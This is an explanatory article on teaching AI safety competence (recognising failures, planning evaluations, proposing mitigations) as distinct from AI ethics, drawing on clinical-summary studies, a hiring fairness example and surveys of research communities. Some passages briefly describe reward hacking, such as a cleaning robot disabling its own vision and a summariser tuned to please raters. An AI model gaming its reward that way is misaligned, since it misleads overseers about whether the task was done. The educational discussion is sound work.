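# Teaching AI Safety Competence as Distinct from AI Ethics

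## What AI safety education is and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety education teaches people to recognise how an AI system fails, plan a test for the failure and propose a way to make it rarer or less harmful. AI ethics education covers the values, norms and social effects relevant to how people build and use AI. Universities have taught computing ethics since the 1970s, but courses called "AI safety" were rare before about 2023.

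A student might have to advise a hospital on whether its doctors may use an AI tool that summarises patients' old notes. A doctor short of time would read the summary first and perhaps nothing else. UC San Diego Health tested a tool of this kind in 2024, before deploying it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tried it on recent records.

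The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Praise was the most common theme (71 instances), followed by missing information (46). Hallucinations and other outright errors came up only 5 times, and possible bias once. In one of the five errors, the summary described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as moderate, but the cardiology note listed it as severe. Another summary left out that the patient was being considered for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes the tool had processed included this. The bias comment concerned a woman whose medication had changed because of premenstrual dysphoric disorder. The summary omitted the disorder, and the physician wondered whether the model tends to overlook women's symptoms.

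The underlying model was OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-4, so these counts are a poor guide to how often a tool from late 2026 would go wrong. They still give a fair idea of what the student should look for.

An instructor in a safety course would want a test plan. The student might start from the worry that a summary drops a fact that would change the patient's treatment. The San Diego comments show that omissions happen but not how often, because the physicians reported only what they happened to notice, and Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination. So the student could propose that doctors first read a sample of full records and list the facts a colleague would need, and only then count how many of those facts appear in the summary. The student would also have to set in advance how many misses the hospital will tolerate, and say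 what should happen if the tool does worse. A link from each sentence to its source note would help a doctor catch the stenosis error, but it would do little for the missing transplant because the summary has no sentence about it to link.

The ethics instructor would set different questions about the same tool. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a Harvard programme that places philosophers in computer science courses so that students think about what technology they should create as well as what they could. It names three skills: identifying ethical problems in advance, reasoning about them with concepts from moral philosophy, and communicating the result. A student taught this way might ask whether patients should have a say in software that processes their records. The student might also ask whether it is fair that the physician is liable for acting on a wrong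 summary, as Kahl and colleagues say is the case, when the tool is meant to spare the physician the reading. Another question is what a good summary contains. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* presents evidence that current models are poorly equipped to capture personal, emotional and value-based information about patients. Whether summaries should include this information is a question about values that has to be answered before anyone can test for it.

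Both students would probably take up the comment about bias. One would look for a way to check whether the tool omits more about women than about men with comparable records. The other would ask what makes such a difference unjust and who owes the patients a remedy.

### A working definition

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, use "AI safety education" to mean raising awareness and baseline competence in three things: recognising common failure modes, planning simple evaluations to check for those risks, and proposing pragmatic mitigations. They describe this as "complementary to, but distinct from" broader AI ethics, which on their account focuses on values, norms and societal implications. (How well that line holds is disputed.)

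The definition is modest, and it fits the course Tan and colleagues taught, a seven-week class without programming labs, mainly for graduate students, at a Japanese science and engineering university. Elsewhere in the paper, where they survey courses, the second item becomes "plan and run evaluations". Adding "run" matters because a student who only plans the hospital test never has to deal with two doctors who disagree about which facts belong on the list, or with a sample of records that turns out to contain hardly any complicated patients.

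A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong, such as leaving relevant facts out of summaries. A single summary that omits a relevant fact is only an instance of that failure mode.

An *evaluation* is a planned test of whether, how often and under what conditions a system fails. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a large evaluation in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes across 18 experimental set-ups. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. The San Diego comments cannot be used to calculate such rates, but they show in more detail how individual omissions look to a working doctor.

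A *mitigation* is a change to a system, its use or its surroundings that makes a failure rarer or less harmful. The San Diego tool used one fixed prompt (the standing instruction to the model) for everyone. Kahl and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the omissions, because emergency physicians and primary care physicians need different things from a record. Writing a separate prompt for each department would be a mitigation. A rule that doctors treat the summary as a starting point and still review the chart themselves would also be one, because it changes how the tool is used.

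*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard illustrations, including an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision to earn that reward. It would be working as specified, but its designers would have specified the wrong goal. A tool that summarises medical records could fail in the same way. In San Diego, physicians sometimes rated a summary positively on the vendor's form and then described its faults in the free-text box. If a vendor trained the tool to maximise those ratings, it could produce summaries that please doctors but still leave things out.

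AI safety *competence* is the ability to recognise failure modes, plan evaluations that check for them and propose suitable mitigations. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework* page similarly describes competences that rest on knowledge, skills and attitudes. It lists 22 of them in the AI literacy framework that the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have written for schools. Competence is easy to confuse with knowing the vocabulary. A student who can define "hallucination" has some of the knowledge, but a competent student can also sketch a sensible test for an unfamiliar tool that drafts discharge letters.

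### Two lines of teaching

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* entry traces computing ethics as a university subject to a medical ethics course that Walter Maner taught at Old Dominion University in Virginia. In 1976, Maner noticed that the problems in the course often became more complicated, or changed altogether, when computers were involved. He built an experimental course for computer science students and in 1978 put together a "starter kit" for other teachers, with course descriptions, objectives and teaching tips.

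The professional bodies followed slowly. In 1991 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main learned society in the field, recommended that undergraduate degrees include about 11 hours on ethical and social issues. Practitioners found the guidance vague, and a panel of 25 experts that first met in 1994 raised the figure to between 50 and 60 hours. *Responsible Robotics* (Vekhter and Biswas, 2023), which recounts this history, adds that about 25 years later ethics had still not spread widely through computer science curricula.

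Technology ethics teaching grew in the late 2010s. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) mentions a crowdsourced list of more than 300 technology ethics classes. Teachers also began to include ethics in technical courses. The Harvard pilot started in spring 2017 and reached fourteen courses within three semesters. Grosz and colleagues, who organised it, had noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it when given a technical design task, so they wanted students to practise ethical reasoning repeatedly during technical work and make it a habit.

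Ethics teaching in computing degrees remains patchy. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites two recent counts. One found that 33% of 250 computing programmes required a standalone ethics course. The other found that 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes required ethics teaching of some kind, including modules inside other courses, while the remaining 45% required none. The counts measure different things in different samples, so the gap between them doesn't show what share of programmes relies on modules.

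Unlike ethics teaching, AI safety teaching grew out of a research programme, and its first advocates mostly wanted more researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a future AI with general abilities at or above human level might threaten humanity's existence. The paper also notes the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risks as a moral priority.

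*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. Amodei and colleagues argued that talk of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and that it was more productive to study accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior arising from poor design. They sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and arrived at five problems:

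- The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
- It games its reward, as with the disabled vision (reward hacking).
- It has to act well although people can check its work only occasionally, for instance when deciding whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone (scalable oversight).
- It experiments while learning, and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
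- It carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

They called these "failure modes", and teachers still use the phrase. A list like this is nearly a syllabus, with a week for each problem, but its examples are invented, which makes it less useful for teaching. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the problems with real-world cases and focuses on aspects of those cases that existing frameworks handle poorly.

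Courses for outsiders came next, mostly online and outside the universities. In the usual format, a small group works through a reading list and meets weekly with a facilitator. Organisers in Cambridge, England, ran early rounds in 2021, and the project became BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that now dominates this kind of teaching. BlueDot Impact says it has trained over 5,000 people since 2022, including staff of AI companies and government policymakers, but this figure does not measure what they can do. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still uses the format, as an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings.

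Most university courses for credit came after that. Princeton held an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment in autumn 2023, listed on its instructor's *Teaching* page. In autumn 2024, Stanford University (2024) offered CS120, an introduction with weekly quizzes and a final project. Harvard offered a graduate course in autumn 2025, and its head teaching assistant recommends that other universities copy it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

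The sequence has at least one clear exception. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) was a credit course years before the others, and it combined safety and ethics from the start. Students first read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then studied fairness, privacy, unemployment and autonomous weapons, and then turned to technical safety research.

### Who needs how much

The largest audience is people who use AI, such as a doctor reading an AI summary on a screen. Users need to know the common failures, check anything important against its source, and recognise when not to use the tool, but they don't need to design an evaluation. The European Commission's June 2026 notice, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, presents a framework for this level in primary and secondary schools, with ethics throughout. Adults at work need the same grounding. *AI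 health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* examines three clinical software failures and finds some causes common to all three, including misplaced trust in vendors' assurances and users whose competence did not match the sophistication of the system.

Some teachers aim to teach non-specialists more than they need as users. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes a semester course at George Mason University, open to students of any subject without prerequisites, in which they learn to evaluate and build AI systems as well as use them. The level a user needs is therefore a minimum, and non-specialists may be able to learn much more in a semester.

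People who build or deploy AI need all three parts of the definition, including the engineers at the records company, the hospital staff who decide whether to switch the tool on, and the student adviser. They have to turn a vague worry into a test, read the result, and defend a mitigation to colleagues who would rather launch without delay. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) sets out a course with this aim for future decision-makers, who practise on realistic cases under uncertainty. For engineers, *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) proposes planned encounters with failure and assessments of whether students rely on AI to the right degree. The assessments target automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Both measures are still design proposals, and the paper states that it has not demonstrated their effects.

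Future safety researchers are the smallest group and need the most training. They may have to invent a test for a failure that nobody yet knows how to measure, whereas a hospital adviser can usually use a known kind of test. Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025) therefore requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, along with the basics of machine learning. Coursework alone doesn't get people to this level. *Math for AI safety* (2026) directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair them with a mentor for a first research project.

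## How safety competence differs from the values taught in AI ethics

Tan and colleagues distinguish safety education from ethics in a one-sentence definition, but they don't argue for the distinction. One argument is that whether an AI system fails, and how often, is a question of fact. Answering it takes skills, such as choosing a sample and designing a test, that people do not learn by reasoning about values. Teachers can teach and test those skills separately from ethics. If these claims hold, safety competence is a distinct thing to learn, even for a student who also needs ethics.

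Critics can dispute every step of this argument. Their most serious objection is that calling an output a failure requires a norm, meaning some view of what the system should have done. If norms are the subject of ethics, then ethics is involved from the start.

### What ethics courses aim for

Ethics courses vary in their aims, but they usually put judgment ahead of technique. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools*, Kuskova, Howell and colleagues (2026) describe a University of Notre Dame course for American high schools that serve many low-income families. They put "ethical judgment over technical proficiency" and define ethical judgment as reasoning about tradeoffs, competing values and uncertainty. Students learn roughly what a neural network is so that they can weigh the consequences of using one. They then work through cases from hiring,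 health care or surveillance in which values such as efficiency and fairness conflict, and use moral theories to reach and defend a position. The teachers do not expect a single correct solution.

In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) say ethics teaching should make students aware early on of harms AI has already caused, because developers who have never heard of a failure find it hard to imagine one. They consider principled ethical reasoning, critical thinking and engagement with other stakeholders equally crucial. They also cite an earlier review of technology ethics classes, which found that the stated outcomes focused far more on conceptual skills than on specific knowledge.

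Some ethics courses are fairly technical. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) examined 24 American syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*. They used a language model to identify themes and checked its counts by hand. Fairness was a main focus in 10 of the graduate courses. At the predominantly white institutions, which made up most of the sample, discussion of fairness mostly covered common definitions, measures and ways of reducing unequal treatment. A syllabus shows only what a teacher plans to cover, but many students of AI ethics evidently learn some quantitative methods.

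These aims overlap with safety competence. Knowing about past harms helps a student recognise failure modes, and the Notre Dame students have to propose safeguards, which are mitigations. Apart from the fairness measures, though, the aims include little about planning an evaluation.

### A hiring model measured four ways

Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist applicants from two groups of 100. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

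| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| All selected | 45 | 24 |

If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, the model selects 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) of the group, or 0.1 + 0.7*q*. That gives 45% for group A and 24% for group B. The gap comes entirely from the difference in *q*, since the model selects equally qualified people at the same rate in both groups.

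Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness for cases like this, and four common ones give a split verdict:

- Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. It selects 45% and 24%, so it fails.
- Equal opportunity requires qualified people to have the same chance in each group. They have an 80% chance in both, so the model passes.
- Equalized odds adds that unqualified people must also have the same chance. They have a 10% chance in both, so the model passes again.
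- Predictive parity requires the shortlisted people from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. The figures are 89% and 67%, so the model fails. An employer who hired the whole shortlist would find that one person in nine from group A was unqualified, and one in three from group B.

No useful model could pass all four while the groups differ in *q*. To shortlist 45 people from group B, it would have to include at least 25 of the 80 unqualified applicants there (31%), compared with 10% in group A. To shortlist only 24 people from group A, it would have to reject at least 26 of the 50 qualified applicants there, so at most 48% of them would be shortlisted, compared with 80% of qualified applicants in group B.

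Producing these figures is part of safety competence, but deciding whether the model is unfair requires a standard of fairness. Someone who thinks an employer owes every qualified applicant the same chance will find nothing wrong. Someone else may think the groups should get equal shares of good jobs, perhaps because group B had worse schools and the difference in *q* is unjust. More data about the model will not settle who is right, although data about the schools might help.

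A student who values equality still has to work out which fairness measure expresses that value, and can't do so by arithmetic. The instructions that Andrews and colleagues gave their language model list demographic parity and equal opportunity under "equality", and equalized odds under "equity". The hiring model fails one of the two equality measures and passes the other.

### Does "failure" already assume a norm?

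Safety competence depends on values, as safety researchers' own definitions show. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) frames the central question of safety as whether a system operates "as it ought to". Feffer and colleagues define harms as infringements of values, principles and rights that people legitimately expect others to respect. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) add that safety work generally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could measure whether it occurs. Research that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. On this view, a failure rate measures how often a system breaches a norm that somebody chose earlier and perhaps never defended.

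Safety competence does rely on norms, but once people fix a norm, whether and how often a system breaches it is a matter of fact. Two people who disagree about fairness can agree that the model selected 45 and 24, and either can be wrong about the numbers without being wrong about fairness. Similarly, a nurse who takes a blood pressure reading relies on a norm of health, because "too high" means too high for somebody's good, but taking the reading properly is a different skill from working out what makes a life go well. Often people also agree on the norm. For example, nobody would defend a medical summary that describes a severely narrowed heart valve as moderate.

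This reply works less well where norms affect what people think to look for. *AI Safety* (2024) raises the worry that a safety effort aimed at visible harm will miss structural harm, which is built into how a system treats some people compared with others. Its example is a system that does not reflect the current public consensus on values and so disadvantages a user. Catching the fault may depend on the user noticing and complaining. In the hiring case, a rejected applicant would probably do neither, because they see only their own rejection and not the selection rates. Someone has to think of comparing groups and decide which ones to compare. The figures for A and B would not show how the model treats disabled applicants or people over fifty.

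So values matter before the count, when someone decides whose treatment to check, and after it, when someone decides what the result means. The count itself is still factual, but that is a weaker claim than "failure is a question of fact." A student's test plan should therefore state its norm (for example, "qualified applicants should have the same chance in both groups"), so that a reader who rejects the norm can see which results to ignore.

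### Skills that reasoning about values does not supply

A student who had thought hard about fairness and settled on equal opportunity might conclude too soon that the model meets this standard because the hiring figure is 80% in both groups. The moral argument for equal opportunity doesn't cover sampling uncertainty, which is large here because group B has only 20 qualified people. If the employer treats these applicants as a sample of those to come, the usual 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for the luck of the sample) runs from about 58% to 92% for group B and from 67% to 89% for group A. The data are compatible with a model that gives either group's qualified applicants an advantage of about 20 percentage points. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many applicants.

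The label "qualified" may itself be wrong, and a larger sample would not fix that. Suppose the label came from managers who underrated people in group B, marking ten applicants as unqualified who would have done the job well. The model selects one of these ten, the same rate at which it selects other applicants marked unqualified. Group B then has 30 qualified applicants, of whom the model selected 17, or 57%. The model fails the equal opportunity test, although the calculation that produced 80% was correct. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a metric can be measured consistently and reported accurately and still fail to identify the capability that the evaluator wants to compare. An ethics course might well make a student more suspicious of the managers, but confirming the suspicion would take something else, such as a second set of ratings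 by people who cannot see which group an applicant belongs to.

The obvious objection is that AI ethics researchers have been measuring AI systems for years. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) surveys the measures that computing researchers use to assess the ethical qualities of AI systems. These include qualitative impact assessments and quantitative measures, but most cover isolated components, such as a model's outputs, rather than the system in its setting. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) credit the ethics literature with many practical auditing methods, including tests for bias and standard documents that describe a model or dataset. A safety instructor who wants students to check a hiring model would probably borrow from this literature.

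Some ethics courses do teach measurement. The argument for distinguishing safety competence from ethics requires only that measuring and reasoning about values are different abilities, so an ethics course that covers both is teaching two things. This means that safety courses have no special claim to safety competence, since students can acquire a good deal of it in a course with "ethics" in the title.

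Harding and Kirk-Giannini list questions about AI that have little to do with reducing harm, such as whether the people who exercise power through an AI system do so legitimately and whether transparency matters for its own sake. A rejected applicant might have a right to an explanation even if explaining the decision prevented no future mistake. A student who knew only how to test for failures would have no reason to consider that right.

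### Can teachers separate the two?

Tan and colleagues set a separate learning objective for evaluation. Students should draft hypotheses about risks, choose suitable tests, and propose mitigations in proportion to the risk. The final project is graded on the clarity of its risk analysis, the suitability of its evaluation methods, the quality of its evidence and argument, and the team's communication. A team could score highly without defending any moral theory. The project still involves values, because teams must also identify who might be harmed and set criteria for success. The end-of-course questionnaire combined ethics and safety reasoning in a single item, so it is impossible to tell from the answers whether students gained one without the other.

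Teachers in a neighbouring subject also write separate objectives for evaluation and ethics. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) reports on 12 courses with public learning objectives. Five include an objective on evaluating software and AI outputs, two on analysing ethics or responsibility, and two on judging when to trust AI. These objectives show how teachers describe their teaching, but not whether students can be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

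*Educating the Agentic Engineer* describes a programming experiment that tested whether two abilities are separate. Beginners had written requests that failed to get working code from an AI model. Researchers replaced the students' informal wording with correct technical vocabulary, but this mostly didn't help. Requests were more likely to succeed when they specified more, such as the inputs, the outputs and the unusual cases. Being able to specify a task is therefore separate from knowing the terminology, and the paper concludes that courses must teach and assess it in its own right. A comparable study for safety and ethics would train one group of students to plan tests and another to reason about values, then give both groups both exams. If each group improved only on the exam that matched its training, the case for separate skills would be much stronger than it is now.

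Some educators think teachers shouldn't separate the two, even if they can. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), a literature review, quotes curricular guidelines that recommend teaching ethical issues within AI applications, because a separate unit might confine ethics to isolated class sessions. The review also reports a warning that students who see ethics as separate from technical work may come to neglect ethics. *AI Governance in Higher Education*, whose lead author is at KU Leuven in Belgium, favours combined courses over separate ones and calls the technical foundations of AI "inseparable" from the ethical and legal challenges.

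These objections apply to separate classes, but the argument for the distinction requires only that teachers can assess the skills separately. A driving examiner marks steering and use of the mirrors separately, although the learner does both at once. A teacher could set the hiring case as one assignment, with one mark for the figures and another for the argument about fairness. A student who argued well from a wrong number would then know to work on the figures. As for which arrangement teaches best, *AI Governance in Higher Education* acknowledges that the field lacks robust evidence about how effective different approaches are.

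### A badly specified goal

Some topics are hard to assign to either safety competence or AI ethics. Suppose an employer asks a developer for a model that finds good engineers. The employer has no records of who was good but knows who stayed for two years, so the developer trains the model to predict who will stay that long. The model may favour people who cannot easily leave, such as those whose visas tie them to the employer.

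Both AI safety and AI ethics cover problems like flawed objectives. *AI Governance in Higher Education* includes flawed goals among the five types of failure in its ethics and governance curriculum. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, lists "objective misspecification" among its safety keywords. According to the paper, safety researchers tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame social systems that build old inequities into the technology. Ethics researchers therefore ask whose interests the objective represents.

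In the hiring problem, the company can test whether staying for two years is correlated with good engineering by comparing the model's rankings with blind reviews of people's work. Whether a company should prefer employees who can't leave is a question of values.

The distinction between safety competence and ethics is less clear when the company hasn't decided what it wants. For example, nobody may have asked whether a "good" engineer argues with a manager about a dangerous design. Until someone decides, nobody can test whether the model does what the company intended, and people often discover what they want only after seeing what the model does. People partly form their values by writing a specification, so a student who learns to specify goals well will be doing some ethics whether or not the syllabus mentions it.

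If the company knowingly wants to hire people who cannot leave and the model finds them, the model is aligned with the company's goals, but the applicants may still have been wronged. A test that compares the model with the company's intentions would not detect that wrong.

### Lessons on "safe use"

Schools often teach "safe use" of AI, including privacy and wellbeing. Neither topic belongs clearly to one field. Tan and colleagues list leaks of training data among the risks that safety education should cover, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini count privacy harms as a safety issue. Roytburg and Miller, however, list data privacy as an ethics keyword.

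Safety competence and ethical reasoning involve different tasks. A pupil who types invented personal details into a chatbot, then opens a new session and tries to get them back, is running a small evaluation. A pupil who asks whether it is all right to paste a friend's message into a chatbot without permission is raising a question about consent, and the friend may have a fair complaint even if nothing leaks. A third pupil memorises the rule "never type in your address", which is sensible but takes neither safety competence nor ethical reasoning to follow. Much "safe use" teaching probably consists of rules like this, and such lessons should not count as evidence that pupils can recognise or test for failures.

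Wellbeing fits the definition of safety competence less well. If a teenager spends an hour every night talking to an AI companion, the system may be working as designed and the teenager may enjoy it, so it is unclear what the failure would be. Finding out whether companions make people lonelier over time would take months and a comparison group, so a pupil couldn't do it by probing the chatbot. A lesson on wellbeing can teach safety competence when it names a specific failure. For example, pupils can check whether a chatbot encourages someone to skip meals by writing a set of messages and agreeing on which answers would be unacceptable, both in advance.

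### The divide between researchers

People who want to keep the subjects apart could point out that researchers already do. Two large studies support them on the facts.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords (114 for safety and 102 for ethics), then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers. They labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

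The two researchers then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Shuffling the labels at random gave significantly lower figures, so chance does not explain the result.

The 83.1% figure describes links between people rather than the people themselves, and 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The study also measured how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships. Such chains connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% that random labels would produce, but only 15.0% of the pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers. Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work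 without writing together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored nearly all of the 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how substantively a paper discusses the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it brings the two fields' concepts or methods together. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged, and 95.4% did. The other 163 papers fell into three groups:

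- 72 were cases of "compartmentalized coexistence", with high integration and low engagement.
- 59 were cases of "critical bridging", with high scores on both.
- 32 were cases of "radical confrontation", with high engagement and low integration.

To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings, so the higher figures are not fully independent of the model.

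The word "disengaged" is also stronger than the scores support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss them much. Someone writing about how image classifiers cope with noisy photographs has little reason to mention the ethics literature. The 95.4% would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for, say, two neighbouring medical specialties.

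Even a complete divide between safety and ethics researchers would be a weak reason to teach the two subjects separately. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they want more integration. If they are right, separate teaching would pass the effects of separate conferences and funding on to students. The divide they measured also differs from the one between testing and values. Their study would count a paper that measures how often a hiring model passes over women as ethics, even though the work is measurement. Students also don't have to choose a side as researchers do. Medical students, for example, have to learn from both statisticians and cardiologists, who mostly publish in different journals.

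### One course, two courses or a bridge

The main argument for teaching safety separately alongside ethics, as Tan and colleagues do, is that course time is short. They found that Japanese course descriptions lean towards ethics and literacy, and that few modules set aside time for structured practice such as planning an evaluation or red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for failures). Test planning is slow and rather dull compared with a debate about surveillance, so students probably won't learn it unless courses reserve hours for it.

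Other educators treat safety as part of ethics or governance. Feffer and colleagues, for example, included awareness of past AI failures among the aims of ethics teaching and tried this out in a class session with a public database of incidents. *AI Governance in Higher Education* lists technical robustness and safety as a core area of AI ethics education, alongside fairness, privacy and others. It criticises what earlier researchers called the "BAG model" (Build, Assess, Govern), in which engineering students build systems, law students study compliance, social science students study the effects, and the groups hardly talk. In a combined course, the same student has to choose a norm and count how often a system breaches it, as they would at work. The risk is that the course leaves out the measurement, so students can discuss types of failure in a seminar without ever having to design a test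 for one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety should be the larger category. They define it as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including bias, misinformation and privacy harms, and they think AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also object to treating safety as a branch of safety engineering, which they say typically involves identifying, analysing and managing risks from hazards. That list is uncomfortably close to the three parts of safety competence. They argue that it excludes work that engineers' methods don't suit, such as theoretical arguments about whether capable AI agents would have reasons to seek power. This is a fair warning for a course that trains future researchers, but it matters less for one that prepares people to advise a hospital, because such a course can reasonably cover only part of the field.

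Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for deliberate bridging, in which people from both fields map their disagreements and work together on shared problems. They don't claim it is always the best approach, and they accept that separate lines of inquiry can be worth keeping. They propose a shared vocabulary that distinguishes empirical disputes from value conflicts. Bridging of this kind still requires separating facts about failures from judgments about values. A similar arrangement probably makes sense for most courses, with shared cases but separate marks for safety and ethics.

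Methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and this problem would make a good assignment. Students could measure how much abuse a filter removes and how often it blocks harmless messages in a minority dialect. They would then debate how many harmless messages it is acceptable to block in order to remove abuse, and who should decide.

Teachers who want technical cases like this will find few in the bridging literature. None of the 59 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers far more often discussed whose values an AI system should learn and how it might learn them.

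## Recognising how AI systems fail

Students need to realise that facts might be missing before they can plan a test for this. Users need the same ability; a doctor reading an AI summary, for example, has to notice the fault in that particular summary.

Recognition here means telling a failing output or design from a sound one when neither is labelled. Suppose a teacher hands out ten AI-drafted discharge letters with the patients' records, and doesn't say how many are faulty or how. A student who picks out the letter with the wrong dose and leaves the sound ones alone has recognised a failure. The teacher could also hand out a one-page plan for a model and see who notices that the developers intend to train it on the wrong target.

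Recognising a failure takes more than knowing its name, because nothing in a letter labels the wrong dose as an error. General distrust of AI isn't enough either. A student who rejects all ten letters catches every error, but the hospital still doesn't know which letters to fix.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of what people do when a chatbot or similar tool gives them false information. It separates *skepticism* (realising that a response may need checking), *verification* (checking it against another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, since a person can check an answer and still miss the error. In one experiment it cites, researchers discredited AI as a source before showing participants false AI-generated claims. This lowered participants'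 trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims.

Learners have to recognise sound outputs as well as faulty ones, because too much distrust also does harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Access may have helped so little because physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this.

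### Five failures and their signs

Introductory teaching commonly covers false statements, breakdown on unfamiliar data, leaked training data, badly specified goals and manipulated inputs. Each has a typical cause and a sign learners can look for.

A language model writes by predicting likely text, so it can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. Tone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. A better sign of error is a precise claim that cannot be verified, such as a figure that does not appear in the source document or a court case that no legal database contains. Another is an answer that changes when the user asks the same question again.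 Lawyers have repeatedly missed such signs. By May 2026, a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations.

A model's explanation does not establish that its answer is correct. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies.

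AI models can fail on unfamiliar data because the patterns they learned in training may not hold there. The output can still look normal. A warning sign is a mismatch between the case and the data used to train or test the model, such as a child's scan in a tool trained on adults, or an accuracy figure from a different hospital. People often rely on a worse sign, the model's agreement with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin) reports three randomised experiments in which people with little feedback on a model's performance judged it by how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. Agreement on easy, familiar cases is weak evidence of how a model will perform on unfamiliar ones.

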